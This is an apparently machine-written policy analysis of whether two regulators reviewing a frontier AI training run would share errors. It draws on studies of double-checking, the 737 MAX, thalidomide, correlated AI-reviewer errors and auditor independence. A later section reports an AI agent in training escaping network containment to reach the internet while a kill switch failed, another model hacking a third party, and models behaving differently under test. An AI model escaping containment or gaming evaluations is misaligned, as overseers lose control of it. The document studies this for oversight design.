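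The result was better where double-checking was optional. Nurses asked for a second check on about a quarter of those doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower when they did. They may have paid more attention because they had a reason to want the check, or the nurses who asked may have been more careful anyway. An observational study can't separate these explanations. A double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

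Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip or shorten double-checks. The reasons included interruptions, heavy workloads and crowded medicine rooms. Often no second nurse was free, and some nurses thought the risk was too low to justify a check. Observed compliance ranged from about half of doses to nearly all. Training, reminders and barcode systems raised compliance in some studies. However, researchers often counted a check as done if somebody had documented it, which shows little about whether the second nurse thought independently. Zhao and colleagues also note that junior nurses may hesitate to question what a senior colleague has prepared.

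Some obstacles to double-checking are mundane. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) describes 230 hours of observation on three English children's wards, where formal checks did not fit the way people worked. In one hospital, a computer trolley in the medicine room took up one person's space, so two nurses could hardly work there together. Less experienced staff did much of the prescribing and verifying, while more experienced nurses gave the drugs. A government could make the same mistake with a second regulator by requiring its signature without giving it the time and staff for a review.

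### When the first reviewer wants a yes

Loan officers, unlike the students, radiologists and nurses, may want a case to be approved. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) studied small-business lending at six Swiss banks. A loan officer proposed a credit rating from 1 to 8 for each business, based on its accounts and on seven questions about matters such as the quality of its management. The loan officer could override the result. For about 77% of the 10,568 ratings, a second person, the credit officer, had to approve the rating and could change it.

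The banks rewarded loan officers, directly or indirectly, for lending more, but did not reward credit officers for volume. So the first reviewer had a reason to present the client favourably, and the second had a reason to be suspicious.

On the available measures, loan officers put in as much effort when someone else had the final say. They answered "average" no more often and made just as many overrides. But when a rating needed approval, they proposed one about 0.2 notches higher, equivalent to raising one client in five by a full notch.

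Credit officers expected this and lowered ratings by about 0.12 notches on average. On those figures, the final ratings were still slightly more generous than if the loan officer had decided alone. Credit officers mainly corrected overrides, for which a loan officer had to file a written reason. They seldom corrected favourable answers to the seven questions, which was how experienced loan officers made their ratings more optimistic. Brown and colleagues conclude that the second approval did not make the ratings more informative.

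The banks did not assign approvals at random, so other differences could explain part of the effect. At the only bank where both arrangements were common, the effect was half as large and no longer significant once the analysis allowed for the loan officers' experience. An effect in this direction is still plausible. A national regulator under pressure to help its own industry might write a favourable assessment and leave the international body to discount it. The body could refuse the run, but it would be relying on a less honest account than the regulator would have written for itself. Giving the international body the company's file and its own access to the evidence would reduce the problem.

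### From individual checkers to agencies

None of these studies observed two agencies. But the people in an agency who read the file and run the tests may put in less effort or copy others for the same reasons as anyone else, and several levels of review within each agency could add to the temptation. The size of any effect seems unlikely to carry over, because a figure such as 25% comes from people who spent about an hour or less on a simulated task for a small payment, while a regulator's reviewers would spend weeks on a case that might make or end their careers.

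A student who relies on a partner saves a few seconds, whereas an agency that relies on another would hire fewer evaluators or skip an expensive test to save money. Such cuts could do more damage, because they affect every application and take years to reverse. But they are easier to detect than inattention, because auditors can count staff and hours, while nobody on a ward can tell from a signature whether the second nurse was paying attention.

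The prospect of a lawsuit could make the second check either stronger or weaker. An agency that expects a court challenge will write down its reasons and record who approved what, which makes individual work identifiable, much as the promise of feedback did. But a company fighting a refusal would certainly use the other regulator's approval as evidence, and the second regulator would know this before it decided. Radiologists, by contrast, don't have to defend a disagreement with a colleague in court unless something goes badly wrong.

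Political pressure makes a regulator more like a loan officer than like a student searching for letters in an experiment. A government that wants a national champion to succeed can pressure its regulator, and a rival government can pressure its nationals at the international body. The laboratory experiments excluded such conflicts of interest by design, so the best results for pairs come from people who had nothing to gain from either answer.

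Blinding the second regulator to the first's decision would also be harder. A screening service can hide the first reader's opinion by changing a setting in its software. A national decision on a frontier training run would probably be in the newspapers within hours, and the company would have a strong incentive to tell the international body about an approval. The two regulators could record their decisions before either announced one, but their staff would still meet at conferences and move between the same few employers.

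The evidence on shared error probably applies to regulators better than the evidence on reduced care, because shared error depends less on motivation. If anything, radiologists have an advantage over regulators, since they see the whole mammogram, while regulators see a file that the company put together.

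## The Boeing 737 MAX and other products reviewed by two regulators

Aviation already has something close to a two-approval process. Before European airlines can fly a new American airliner, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify its design and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) must validate it by confirming that it meets European rules. Both agencies approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

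The 737 MAX case doesn't exactly match a two-approval rule, because a refusal by EASA would have kept the aircraft out of Europe but not out of the United States. It still shows how two capable regulators came to approve the same dangerous design.

### The software and its single sensor

Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing added it because the MAX's handling would otherwise not have met the regulations when its nose was high, for instance when approaching a stall. EASA's flight tests later confirmed that the aircraft can fly and land safely without MCAS.

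MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The aircraft has two vanes that measure this angle, but MCAS relied on only one, so a single faulty vane could activate it. On the Ethiopian flight, the left vane read 74.5 degrees while the right one read 15.3. According to FAA (2020), if the pilot countered MCAS with the electric trim switch and then let go, the software waited five seconds and pushed the nose down again. Each push moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, however far it had already moved, until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column.

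Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds, during which the stabiliser would move just over one degree. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities looked for studies supporting the guidance and found none. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), is the most detailed official account of how the FAA came to approve MCAS.

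### What Boeing told each authority

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, separate groups received information about it in fragments, which made its importance hard to recognise. Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres and later extended it to low speeds, but didn't update its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe the change. The panel concluded that FAA engineers could not have learned from the documents Boeing submitted how MCAS was built, which signals it used or how far it could move the stabiliser.

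According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had failed to submit certification documents on changes to MCAS, including a large increase in its power to lower the nose. A second report by the inspector general, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

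Boeing also rated an unintended activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, rather than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", so it could analyse the failure less rigorously. GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (2022), a comparison of the two authorities by the US Congress's audit office, explains that the FAA uses the manufacturer's risk analysis to decide what to check itself. A low rating could therefore both misinform the FAA and lead it to check other things instead.

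EASA was no better informed. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) states that MCAS was "not adequately highlighted" as either novel or critical during the original validation. The report doesn't list which documents about MCAS EASA received, so it is unclear whether a more persistent reader could have worked out from them how the system functioned.

Some of this may have been deliberate. Boeing removed MCAS from the draft crew manual, which left the FAA board that sets pilot training without full information about it. The US Justice Department alleged that Boeing employees had lied to the FAA about MCAS to avoid expensive simulator training. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle the case, but a jury acquitted the only employee who stood trial.

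### Who examined MCAS

The United States and the European Union signed an agreement in 2008 to stop their aviation authorities from repeating each other's work. The authority in the manufacturer's home country leads the review, and the other validates. According to GAO, the ultimate aim is for the validating authority to accept the other's decisions without further review. The two authorities admit that they have not reached that aim, but in 2016, while both were reviewing the MAX, they adopted a plan to make the validator even less involved.

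EASA therefore concentrated on the new features that had been pointed out to it, on points where compliance was difficult, and on differences between European and American rules. It looked closely at the new engines, the electronically controlled spoilers and the cockpit displays, and also covered unreliable airspeed readings, electrical wiring, cybersecurity and damage from burst tyres. The list of topics in EASA's report doesn't include MCAS, which EASA apparently left to the FAA.

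The FAA, in turn, left most of the work to Boeing. American law allows the FAA to delegate checks to a unit of the manufacturer's employees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA initially delegated about 40% of the certification plans for the MAX. It later delegated 79 of 91, and by March 2017 all of them, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. The FAA at first kept the safety documents for MCAS, but then delegated those too. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, while Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, some of whom showed signs of undue pressure.

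EASA relied on the FAA to review MCAS, and the FAA relied on Boeing. Both regulators therefore approved the aircraft with hardly any independent review of the software that brought it down.

Heavy delegation is normal, so it can't be the whole explanation. The FAA typically delegates at least 90% of such checks, and European manufacturers make all their own compliance findings under EASA's supervision. But EASA's engineers examine the technical basis of a sample of high-risk findings before approving a design. GAO says the FAA, which led the review of the MAX, doesn't customarily do this in its final review.

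### Shared information or reliance on the other regulator?

If Boeing had described MCAS clearly to both authorities and nothing else had changed, EASA would probably have examined the system, because the agency chose its topics largely by novelty and closely scrutinised the new spoilers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed the FAA would likely have demanded a special analysis if its engineers had known the details. That analysis would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots control with the column. Better information alone might have been enough, even with the agreement and the delegation in place.

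If EASA had reviewed the whole aircraft itself from the same poor documents, a diligent reader could still have missed the danger, because Boeing had scattered the description of MCAS across revisions of documents for an older model and left out the system's extension to low speeds. But an engineer responsible for approving MCAS might have asked for more information or tried the system in a simulator with a failed vane. The panel believed that direct FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would likely have led to a safer design, which suggests that a direct review by EASA might have too.

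If either change could have prevented the crashes, it makes no sense to divide the blame between shared information and reliance by percentage. The two causes also reinforced each other, since EASA left MCAS to the FAA partly because nobody had told EASA that MCAS was important.

Some of EASA's other misses had less to do with reliance on the FAA. EASA had both wiring and unreliable airspeed on its list for the original validation, but later found faults in each. A failure in one bundle of wires could have made the stabiliser move by itself, a risk that proper use of the wiring rules should have eliminated. The procedure for unreliable airspeed, which pilots would eventually have to follow after a vane failed, gave them too much to do. EASA doesn't say how closely it examined either topic the first time. It might have checked only a sample, trusted the FAA on the details, or found these faults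 as hard to see as the FAA did.

The official reports show little sign of diffusion of responsibility in the psychologists' sense. They don't describe EASA engineers slackening because the FAA was also checking, or suggest that the FAA took less care because EASA would look at the aircraft afterwards. EASA's engineers checked less as a matter of policy, because their governments had told them not to repeat the FAA's work. A fair test for reduced care would compare how closely EASA examines a new flight-control function on an Airbus, where it is the lead regulator, with how closely it examines one on a Boeing.

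EASA continued to follow the FAA after the first crash. On November 7, 2018, the FAA let the aircraft keep flying but issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond if the stabiliser moved by itself. EASA endorsed the directive and published it the same day, four months before the second crash.

### EASA's separate assessment

After the Ethiopian crash, China grounded the MAX on March 11, 2019, and EASA did so on March 12, because the two accidents looked alike. The FAA waited until March 13, when satellite data and physical evidence from the crash site linked the accidents. Each authority could ground the aircraft in its own airspace, so the more cautious ones didn't have to persuade the FAA first.

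EASA then announced that it would decide for itself whether the aircraft could return to service. It assigned around 20 experts for about 20 months, according to EASA (2020). The FAA spent more than 60,000 hours on its review and this time made every finding on the MCAS changes itself.

EASA began by asking why the aircraft needed MCAS at all, and then reviewed the whole flight control system. It audited Boeing and the supplier of the flight control computer. Its pilots evaluated failures in simulators and flew the modified aircraft. In a statement partway through this work, EASA mentioned 70 test points in the flight and simulator evaluation and a full week of flight tests. Some simulated failures produced different results from those Boeing had recorded as expected. EASA judged none of these cases unsafe, but an authority that had only read Boeing's documents wouldn't have found the discrepancies.

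EASA and the FAA eventually required the same changes to the aircraft. MCAS now compares both vanes, activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and leaves the pilots enough control to recover. Boeing also had to separate the wires. EASA went further than the FAA in two main ways. It explicitly allowed pilots to silence a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, if it had gone off by mistake. It also banned certain high-precision landings, because Boeing hadn't suitably tested what would happen if a sensor failed during one, and EASA's own simulator tests were not fully reassuring.

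This short list may understate what EASA contributed. The FAA consulted the other authorities throughout, so some of the common requirements may have come from Europe. EASA also got Boeing to agree to do further work after the aircraft returned to service, including a more reliable way to measure the angle of attack.

The FAA cleared the aircraft on November 18, 2020, and EASA followed ten weeks later, on January 27, 2021. Part of that gap was a 28-day public consultation. EASA's questions may also have lengthened the work that all the authorities shared, so its review may have added more than ten weeks in total.

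The second assessment was still only partly independent. According to the FAA, all the authorities "reviewed identical data from Boeing". EASA also used Boeing's engineering simulator, and when the pandemic restricted its access, it relied partly on other authorities' tests for one type of failure. A flaw in the simulator could have misled everyone who used it. In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review had found that the simulator's manual trim wheel did not reproduce the force a pilot would have to apply in the real aircraft.

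EASA's second assessment shows what a determined second reviewer can find by running its own tests, but the conditions were unusually favourable. EASA knew where to look because of two crashes, and Boeing couldn't sell the aircraft in Europe until EASA was satisfied. A regulator reviewing a training run before anything has gone wrong would have no such evidence to guide it, and would probably have less time than the 20 months EASA took.

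### Thalidomide in the United States

In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women abroad were taking for morning sickness. A German company had sold it since 1957, and it was on the market in many other countries. Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had just joined the FDA, thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate.

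Under the law at the time, the company could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey repeatedly returned the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a Scottish doctor, Leslie Florence, who had seen signs of nerve damage in patients taking the drug. She began to worry about its effect on a fetus. In May she asked the company for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, but it had none that satisfied her.

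The German manufacturer of thalidomide withdrew the drug in November 1961, after doctors in Germany and Australia had linked it to severe birth defects. Richardson-Merrell dropped its application for US approval the following March. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but only 17 known cases were in the United States, where Richardson-Merrell had given tablets to doctors for supposed trials.

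Kelsey had a legal duty to decide for herself and a warning that didn't come from the applicant, both of which EASA lacked in 2017. But Britain did not then require a government review of a drug's safety before sale, and West German controls were weak, so she was mainly refusing to rely on the drug's popularity, not overruling a careful foreign regulator.

Frances Kelsey's refusals to approve thalidomide at the FDA delayed the drug until evidence that it caused birth defects arrived from countries already using it. Two regulators reviewing a training run that nobody had yet carried out could not count on such evidence, however long they waited.

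### How often drug regulators agree

The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) now review many of the same drugs. In 2020 Mwango Kashoki of the FDA and colleagues at both agencies published *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications 2014–2016*, which covered 107 applications. The agencies agreed on whether to approve a drug between 91% and 98% of the time. They disagreed most often because they drew different conclusions about how well a drug worked, and sometimes because the company had given them different clinical data.

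Such high agreement could mean that both agencies are usually right, so it doesn't show that they share errors. If each made the right decision 95% to 99% of the time, they would agree roughly this often even if their errors were unrelated.

Companies also tend to submit drugs they expect to pass, so many of the decisions were probably easy. The two agencies confer regularly, so one could sometimes help the other avoid a mistake or persuade it to make one. Later withdrawals and safety warnings would reveal some of the drugs both should have refused, though a drug can also prove harmful in a way no reviewer could have foreseen.

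Still, the disagreements show that two expert agencies can reach different conclusions from the same data. But when both rely on a file that leaves something out, as happened with MCAS, neither sees what is missing.

### What cases like these leave out

The 737 MAX and thalidomide cases are famous for how they ended, with two regulators failing in the first and one succeeding in the second. Cases chosen this way can show that a mechanism exists, but not how common it is. A fair estimate of the joint miss rate would need a list of every dangerous design that manufacturers submitted, including those that one or both authorities turned back, and no such list exists. GAO compared the American and European processes in detail and still couldn't tell whether they led to different safety outcomes.

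When a regulator objects to a design, the manufacturer usually changes it, and any accident the change prevented doesn't appear in the statistics. In the years before 2019, airliners had a fatal crash only about once in every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Second reviews may account for some of that low rate, but nobody can say how much.

A second regulator can prevent accidents even before it reviews an application. FAA rules require an aircraft's tail to withstand a strike by an eight-pound bird, while the European rule specifies four pounds. EASA requires manufacturers to assess the danger from volcanic ash, and the FAA has no equivalent rule. Boeing and Airbus told GAO that they design to whichever requirement is stricter, so passengers benefit from both sets of rules without either authority having to reject a design.

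We know that Kelsey was right only because other countries sold the drug she kept off the American market. If a two-approval rule worked as intended, no one would carry out a training run that either regulator had refused, so the regulators might never learn whether the refusal had prevented a disaster or stopped a safe run.

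## Sources of shared error in reviewing a frontier training run

Aviation authorities can fly an aircraft before they approve it, but two regulators deciding on a training run would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. Their evidence would be the developer's plan and safety case, results from earlier models, forecasts of the new model's capabilities, and details of the developer's security. The more of this evidence the second regulator can gather for itself, the less likely it is to miss a danger merely because the first one did.

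### Evidence available before a run

Only the developer can write the training plan, because it alone decides which data to use and what behaviour to reward. A second regulator could question the developer's staff or demand the documents behind the plan, but it could not get a different plan from anyone else. It could still write its own safety argument, and might learn more by trying to argue that the run is unsafe.

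Safety cases usually support a decision to deploy a system in a particular setting, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Before training there is no system to deploy, so the argument has to be about the process, for example whether the developer can contain the model and would notice if it misbehaved. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier run continues in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

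Results from earlier models are easier to obtain independently. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the inputs to the company's risk assessments, including evaluations of its models, outside research, expert advice, experience with other deployed models and investigations of serious incidents. A second regulator could commission its own research and test any model on the market. It would need the company's cooperation, or a legal power, to read incident records and test unreleased models, the newest of which is probably the most similar to the planned one.

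A smaller training run is the closest thing to a test of the planned model. In August 2026 OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and evaluated smaller-scale models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it wanted to assess how the models behaved, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that the models pursue the goals their developers intend. A second regulator could run its own tests on those smaller models if the company handed them over, but it could hardly train its own version without the company's code and data.

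Forecasts of capability usually extend a trend from smaller or earlier models. The developer has the most data, but an outside body could make its own forecast from public test results and estimates of computing power. A second forecast helps less than it seems to, because if both forecasters extend the same trend, both will miss the same break in it, even if they have had no contact with each other.

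The second regulator could be most independent in reviewing security, because the data centre and its network restrictions exist before the run begins. It could inspect the building and hire people to attack the defences, if the company and its government would allow this despite their worries about secrecy.

Some facts will come into existence only during training, however much information the regulators gather beforehand. The joint miss rate, *J*, doesn't count dangers that nobody could have discovered before training. Suppose that out of 1,000 applications, 100 are for runs with discoverable dangers, and another 20 are for runs that would cause harm for reasons nobody could have foreseen. If a second approval cuts the miss rate from 10% to 1%, the number of runs with discoverable dangers that start falls from 10 to 1. If both regulators approve the other 20, the total number of harmful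 runs falls from 30 to 21, a reduction of 30%, even though the second approval removes 90% of the misses.

### A problem that appeared during training

On September 20, 2026, an AI agent in an OpenAI training run got onto the public internet. OpenAI had routed the agent's traffic to an offline copy of the web, but the agent found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. It resumed training on October 1 with offline environments and stronger controls, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports.

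OpenAI's safety case for this work assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Two regulators reviewing the file beforehand would both have read those assumptions, and neither would have found the gap by reading more carefully. But the gap was in the network, not in the unfinished model, so a regulator that sent its own team to attack the restrictions might have found it. A regulator that knew about the gap would presumably have refused the run until OpenAI closed it, so a second review could have caught this danger.

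It is hard to say how good that chance would have been. OpenAI already had a strong reason to look for such gaps. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company had upgraded its security after an earlier incident, an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and that the upgrades proved insufficient. A kill switch also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). An outside team would have known less about the network than OpenAI's engineers did, but it would not have shared their belief that the upgrades had worked.

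Tests miss some problems even when the model exists. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, so OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned. If two regulators had run the old evaluations, both would have got clean results, and the second result would have added almost no information.

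### Shared tests, contractors and experts

Regulators will be tempted to use the same tests, because good tests are expensive and common ones make results comparable. The closest precedent for two governments testing the same frontier model is *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, which the British and American AI safety institutes published jointly in December 2024. Each institute ran its own set of cybersecurity challenges. On the American set, o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best other model. But on the British set, it solved 36% of the challenges at one skill level, compared with 46% for the best other model.

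o1 looked like the strongest available model at hacking on one government's test but not on the other's. If both institutes had used the American set, their agreement would have seemed to confirm the result. The disagreement shows how much a verdict can depend on the choice of test, though not which result was closer to the truth.

The institutes have also divided the work between them. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and that the British institute had sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, mainly in safeguards against biological misuse. Looking for different dangers makes it less likely that both institutes overlook the same one for the same reason, but it also means that only one institute checks each danger. Neither institute was deciding whether to let a training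 run start, so their records contain no approvals from which to count shared misses.

A model may also behave differently when it is under test, which would mislead both reviewers.

Outside testers can introduce errors of their own. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that an AI model it was developing had gained access to the internet and hacked a third party's system. An independent testing company working with Meta had misconfigured something, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). If two regulators hired the same testing company, or one hired it and the other relied on the developer's report of its results, a single configuration error could spoil both reviews.

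Advice can also lead both regulators into the same error. A government has few specialists to choose from when it needs to judge a claim about, say, biological weapons, and the specialists who know most about frontier models have often worked with the developers. Two regulators might consult the same person without knowing it. Even if they consult different people, both advisers may have learned which dangers to worry about from the same papers.

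### AI systems that check the file

A regulator with too few experts would probably have AI systems read the file, search the code and analyse test results. If both regulators did this, their errors could be correlated even if their staff never spoke to each other.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

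Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They too found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. They also found that a model acting as judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it. A regulator's AI reviewer that is similar to the developer's model may therefore miss what the developer's own checks missed and rate the result too highly.

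These two papers used models that are now well out of date and tested them mostly on exam-style questions. Two studies from 2026 had AI systems review scientific papers, which is closer to a regulator's work.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and the rest from three AI reviewers, built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. On a combined score for correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2 got 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for each paper's best human reviewer. But the AI reviewers repeated each other much more than humans did, with an overlap of 21.0% for pairs of AI reviewers and 3.1% for pairs of humans. Kim and colleagues conclude that a panel of AI reviewers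 would probably be less diverse than a panel of people.

The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper and averaged 4.2, whereas human reviews averaged 8.8. A short list tends to contain the most obvious points, so the cap may have increased the overlap. Kim and colleagues also report that one human reviewer raised 25.8% of the points another raised. That is hard to reconcile with the 3.1% figure unless matches were counted differently for each.

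In November 2026, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted the errors themselves, inserting 357 mistakes, from subtle to blatant, into 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning (*Auditing AI peer reviewers*). Some were faulty equations or inconsistent numbers, while others misreported what a cited paper had found. Twelve AI review systems then read the papers. For six of the systems, the correlations between which of the 177 astrophysics errors each one caught ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. Two reviewers' misses correlate exactly as strongly as their catches, so these figures are estimates of ρ.

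The misses of two of the best systems, Skepthical and Claude Code, had a correlation of 0.27. Zubeldia and colleagues built Skepthical from several companies' models and gave Claude Code, a coding agent, detailed instructions. Skepthical caught 70.6% of the errors and Claude Code caught 61.0%. These figures imply that about 17% of the errors escaped both systems, compared with 11% if their misses had been independent and 29% for Skepthical alone.

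Low correlation didn't always make the pair effective. The two systems' catches were almost unrelated for both numerical mistakes and misreported citations, with a correlation of about 0.04. The systems caught 80% and 91% of the numerical mistakes, so about 2% got past both. But they caught 47% and 27% of the misreported citations, so about 40% got past both. Two regulators with independent errors could likewise both miss a kind of danger that neither was good at finding.

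The citation errors also help explain why the overall correlation is higher than 0.04. The published detection rates imply that a little under half of that correlation arises because some kinds of error are harder for both systems to detect, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory.

Skepthical did better on citations because it is designed to always fetch and read the cited papers. Claude Code could have fetched them too, but never did. Fetching gave no advantage on the machine-learning papers, where the models seemed to have more background knowledge. A regulator with the right to collect its own evidence might similarly not use that right, and its review might suffer most on unfamiliar subjects.

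### Why the measures give different impressions

These studies measured different things, so one study's finding that AI reviewers are repetitive does not contradict another's finding that they catch visibly different errors.

| Study | What it measured | Result | Can it stand in for ρ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliot Kim and colleagues | How often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% on one set of questions | No, because it ignores how often both are wrong |
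| Kim, Yoon and colleagues | Overlap between the criticisms that two reviewers raise | 21.0% for AI pairs, 3.1% for human pairs | No, because nobody knows which faults both missed |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Correlation between the planted errors that two systems catch | 0.2 to 0.54 | Yes, for errors like the planted ones |

Overlap can even be higher when correlation is lower. Two independent reviewers who each catch 90% of faults will both catch 82% of the faults that either one catches, although ρ is zero. If each catches only 20% and ρ is 0.5, that share falls to 43%. This happens because overlap, like the rate of agreement, rises with accuracy.

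The 60% figure covers only identical mistakes, but *J* also includes dangerous runs that both regulators approve because of different mistakes, for instance if one misjudges the model's capabilities and the other the security.

Planted errors have their own weakness, because the experimenters choose what to plant. A good enough reviewer could have found every error in the benchmark by reading the paper and the sources it cited. The benchmark therefore can't show what happens when a file's author leaves the problem out. It also can't show whether regulators would gain by choosing AI reviewers from different companies, since two of the six entries pooled the errors caught by three companies' models.

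### What no reviewer has learned

Some errors are hard to catch because every reviewer lacks the same knowledge. Zietsman (2026) tested this on a small scale by planting bugs in short functions and asking AI systems to review them. One system, Claude, caught all five textbook bugs every time. Zietsman then wrote five functions that were wrong only by the conventions of a particular industry, and had four systems review each one five times.

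In every attempt, all four models missed a bug that broke a rule about which medical codes can serve as a patient's main diagnosis. Another function swapped the fuel reserves that jet and piston aircraft must carry. Gemini caught the swap every time, but the other three never did, and Claude even defended the swapped values as the official rule. A second reviewer from another company would therefore have helped catch the fuel bug but not the medical code bug.

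Zietsman calls these results directional only. The sample is tiny, two of the four systems came from the same family of models, and the bugs were chosen to test the theory. Still, the results are what one would expect, because the dangers of a new training run are by definition missing from the training of any reviewer, human or machine.

Combining people with AI may work better than combining AI systems. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a comparison on 2,133 medical cases in which doctors' errors differed more from models' errors than the models' errors differed from each other. But in mammography, the cancers that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI.

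AI reviewers can also copy earlier findings. Amoei and colleagues describe a trial in which a language model repeated all of a clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first. The analysis was post hoc and covered only 58 cases, but the gap is large. An AI reviewer that receives the first regulator's findings along with the file may simply repeat them.

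### Grading an auditor's independence

In September 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander published a protocol for grading how independent an auditor is of the AI agent it audits. It covers who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor's AI shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. Each factor gets a grade from 0 to 3.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited system | What the evidence is |
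|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, but some of the same tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate firm that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | Signed logs with an outside witness, which reveal later changes |
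| 3 | A body that a third party appoints, with enforceable access | No component that involves machine learning | Records from secure hardware, which also reveal fabrication at the source |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. A national regulator with a legal right of access would get a 3 for control. But if it checked the developer's system with another copy of the same model, its overall grade would be 0, and a second regulator that did the same would also get 0. If the company won't disclose which components it uses, the grade for shared components can't exceed 1.

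The protocol also requires auditors to record what each piece of evidence covers, because a genuine record can be incomplete. One company that checked 3,413 public addresses excluded 82 because its software might have read only part of their content. A regulator could confirm that nobody had tampered with a test log without knowing that it stopped halfway.

Ghanem and Al-Bander then calculated how often various audits would catch and report a fault that the audited system had missed. The modelled results in the next table follow from values they chose, and nobody has observed these results in a real audit. The model has four kinds of fault, and the table shows the kind each audit is worst at catching.

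| Audit | Grades for control, components and evidence | Modelled chance of catching and reporting the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, witnessed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% |
| Internal team, no shared components, secure records | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, no shared components, secure records | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% |
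| Regulator's auditor, no shared components, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 0% |

In this model, an internal team with different technology does far better than an outside firm that uses the same kind of model as the company it audits. A regulator's auditor that relies on the provider's logs catches at least 86% of the faults that leave a trace in those logs, but none of the others.

The order of these results is more believable than their size. The internal team in the first row catches and reports 5.9% of the faults that appear in the logs, but Ghanem and Al-Bander show that this could range from 2.0% to 15.7% under other plausible values. The 77.3% falls to 45.8% if a grade of 3 for components is no better than a grade of 2 at faults that fixed, rule-based checks can't settle. Only the value for grade 2 was measured, in the earlier study of nine AI judges. The model also leaves out false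 alarms, so an auditor that objected to everything would score perfectly.

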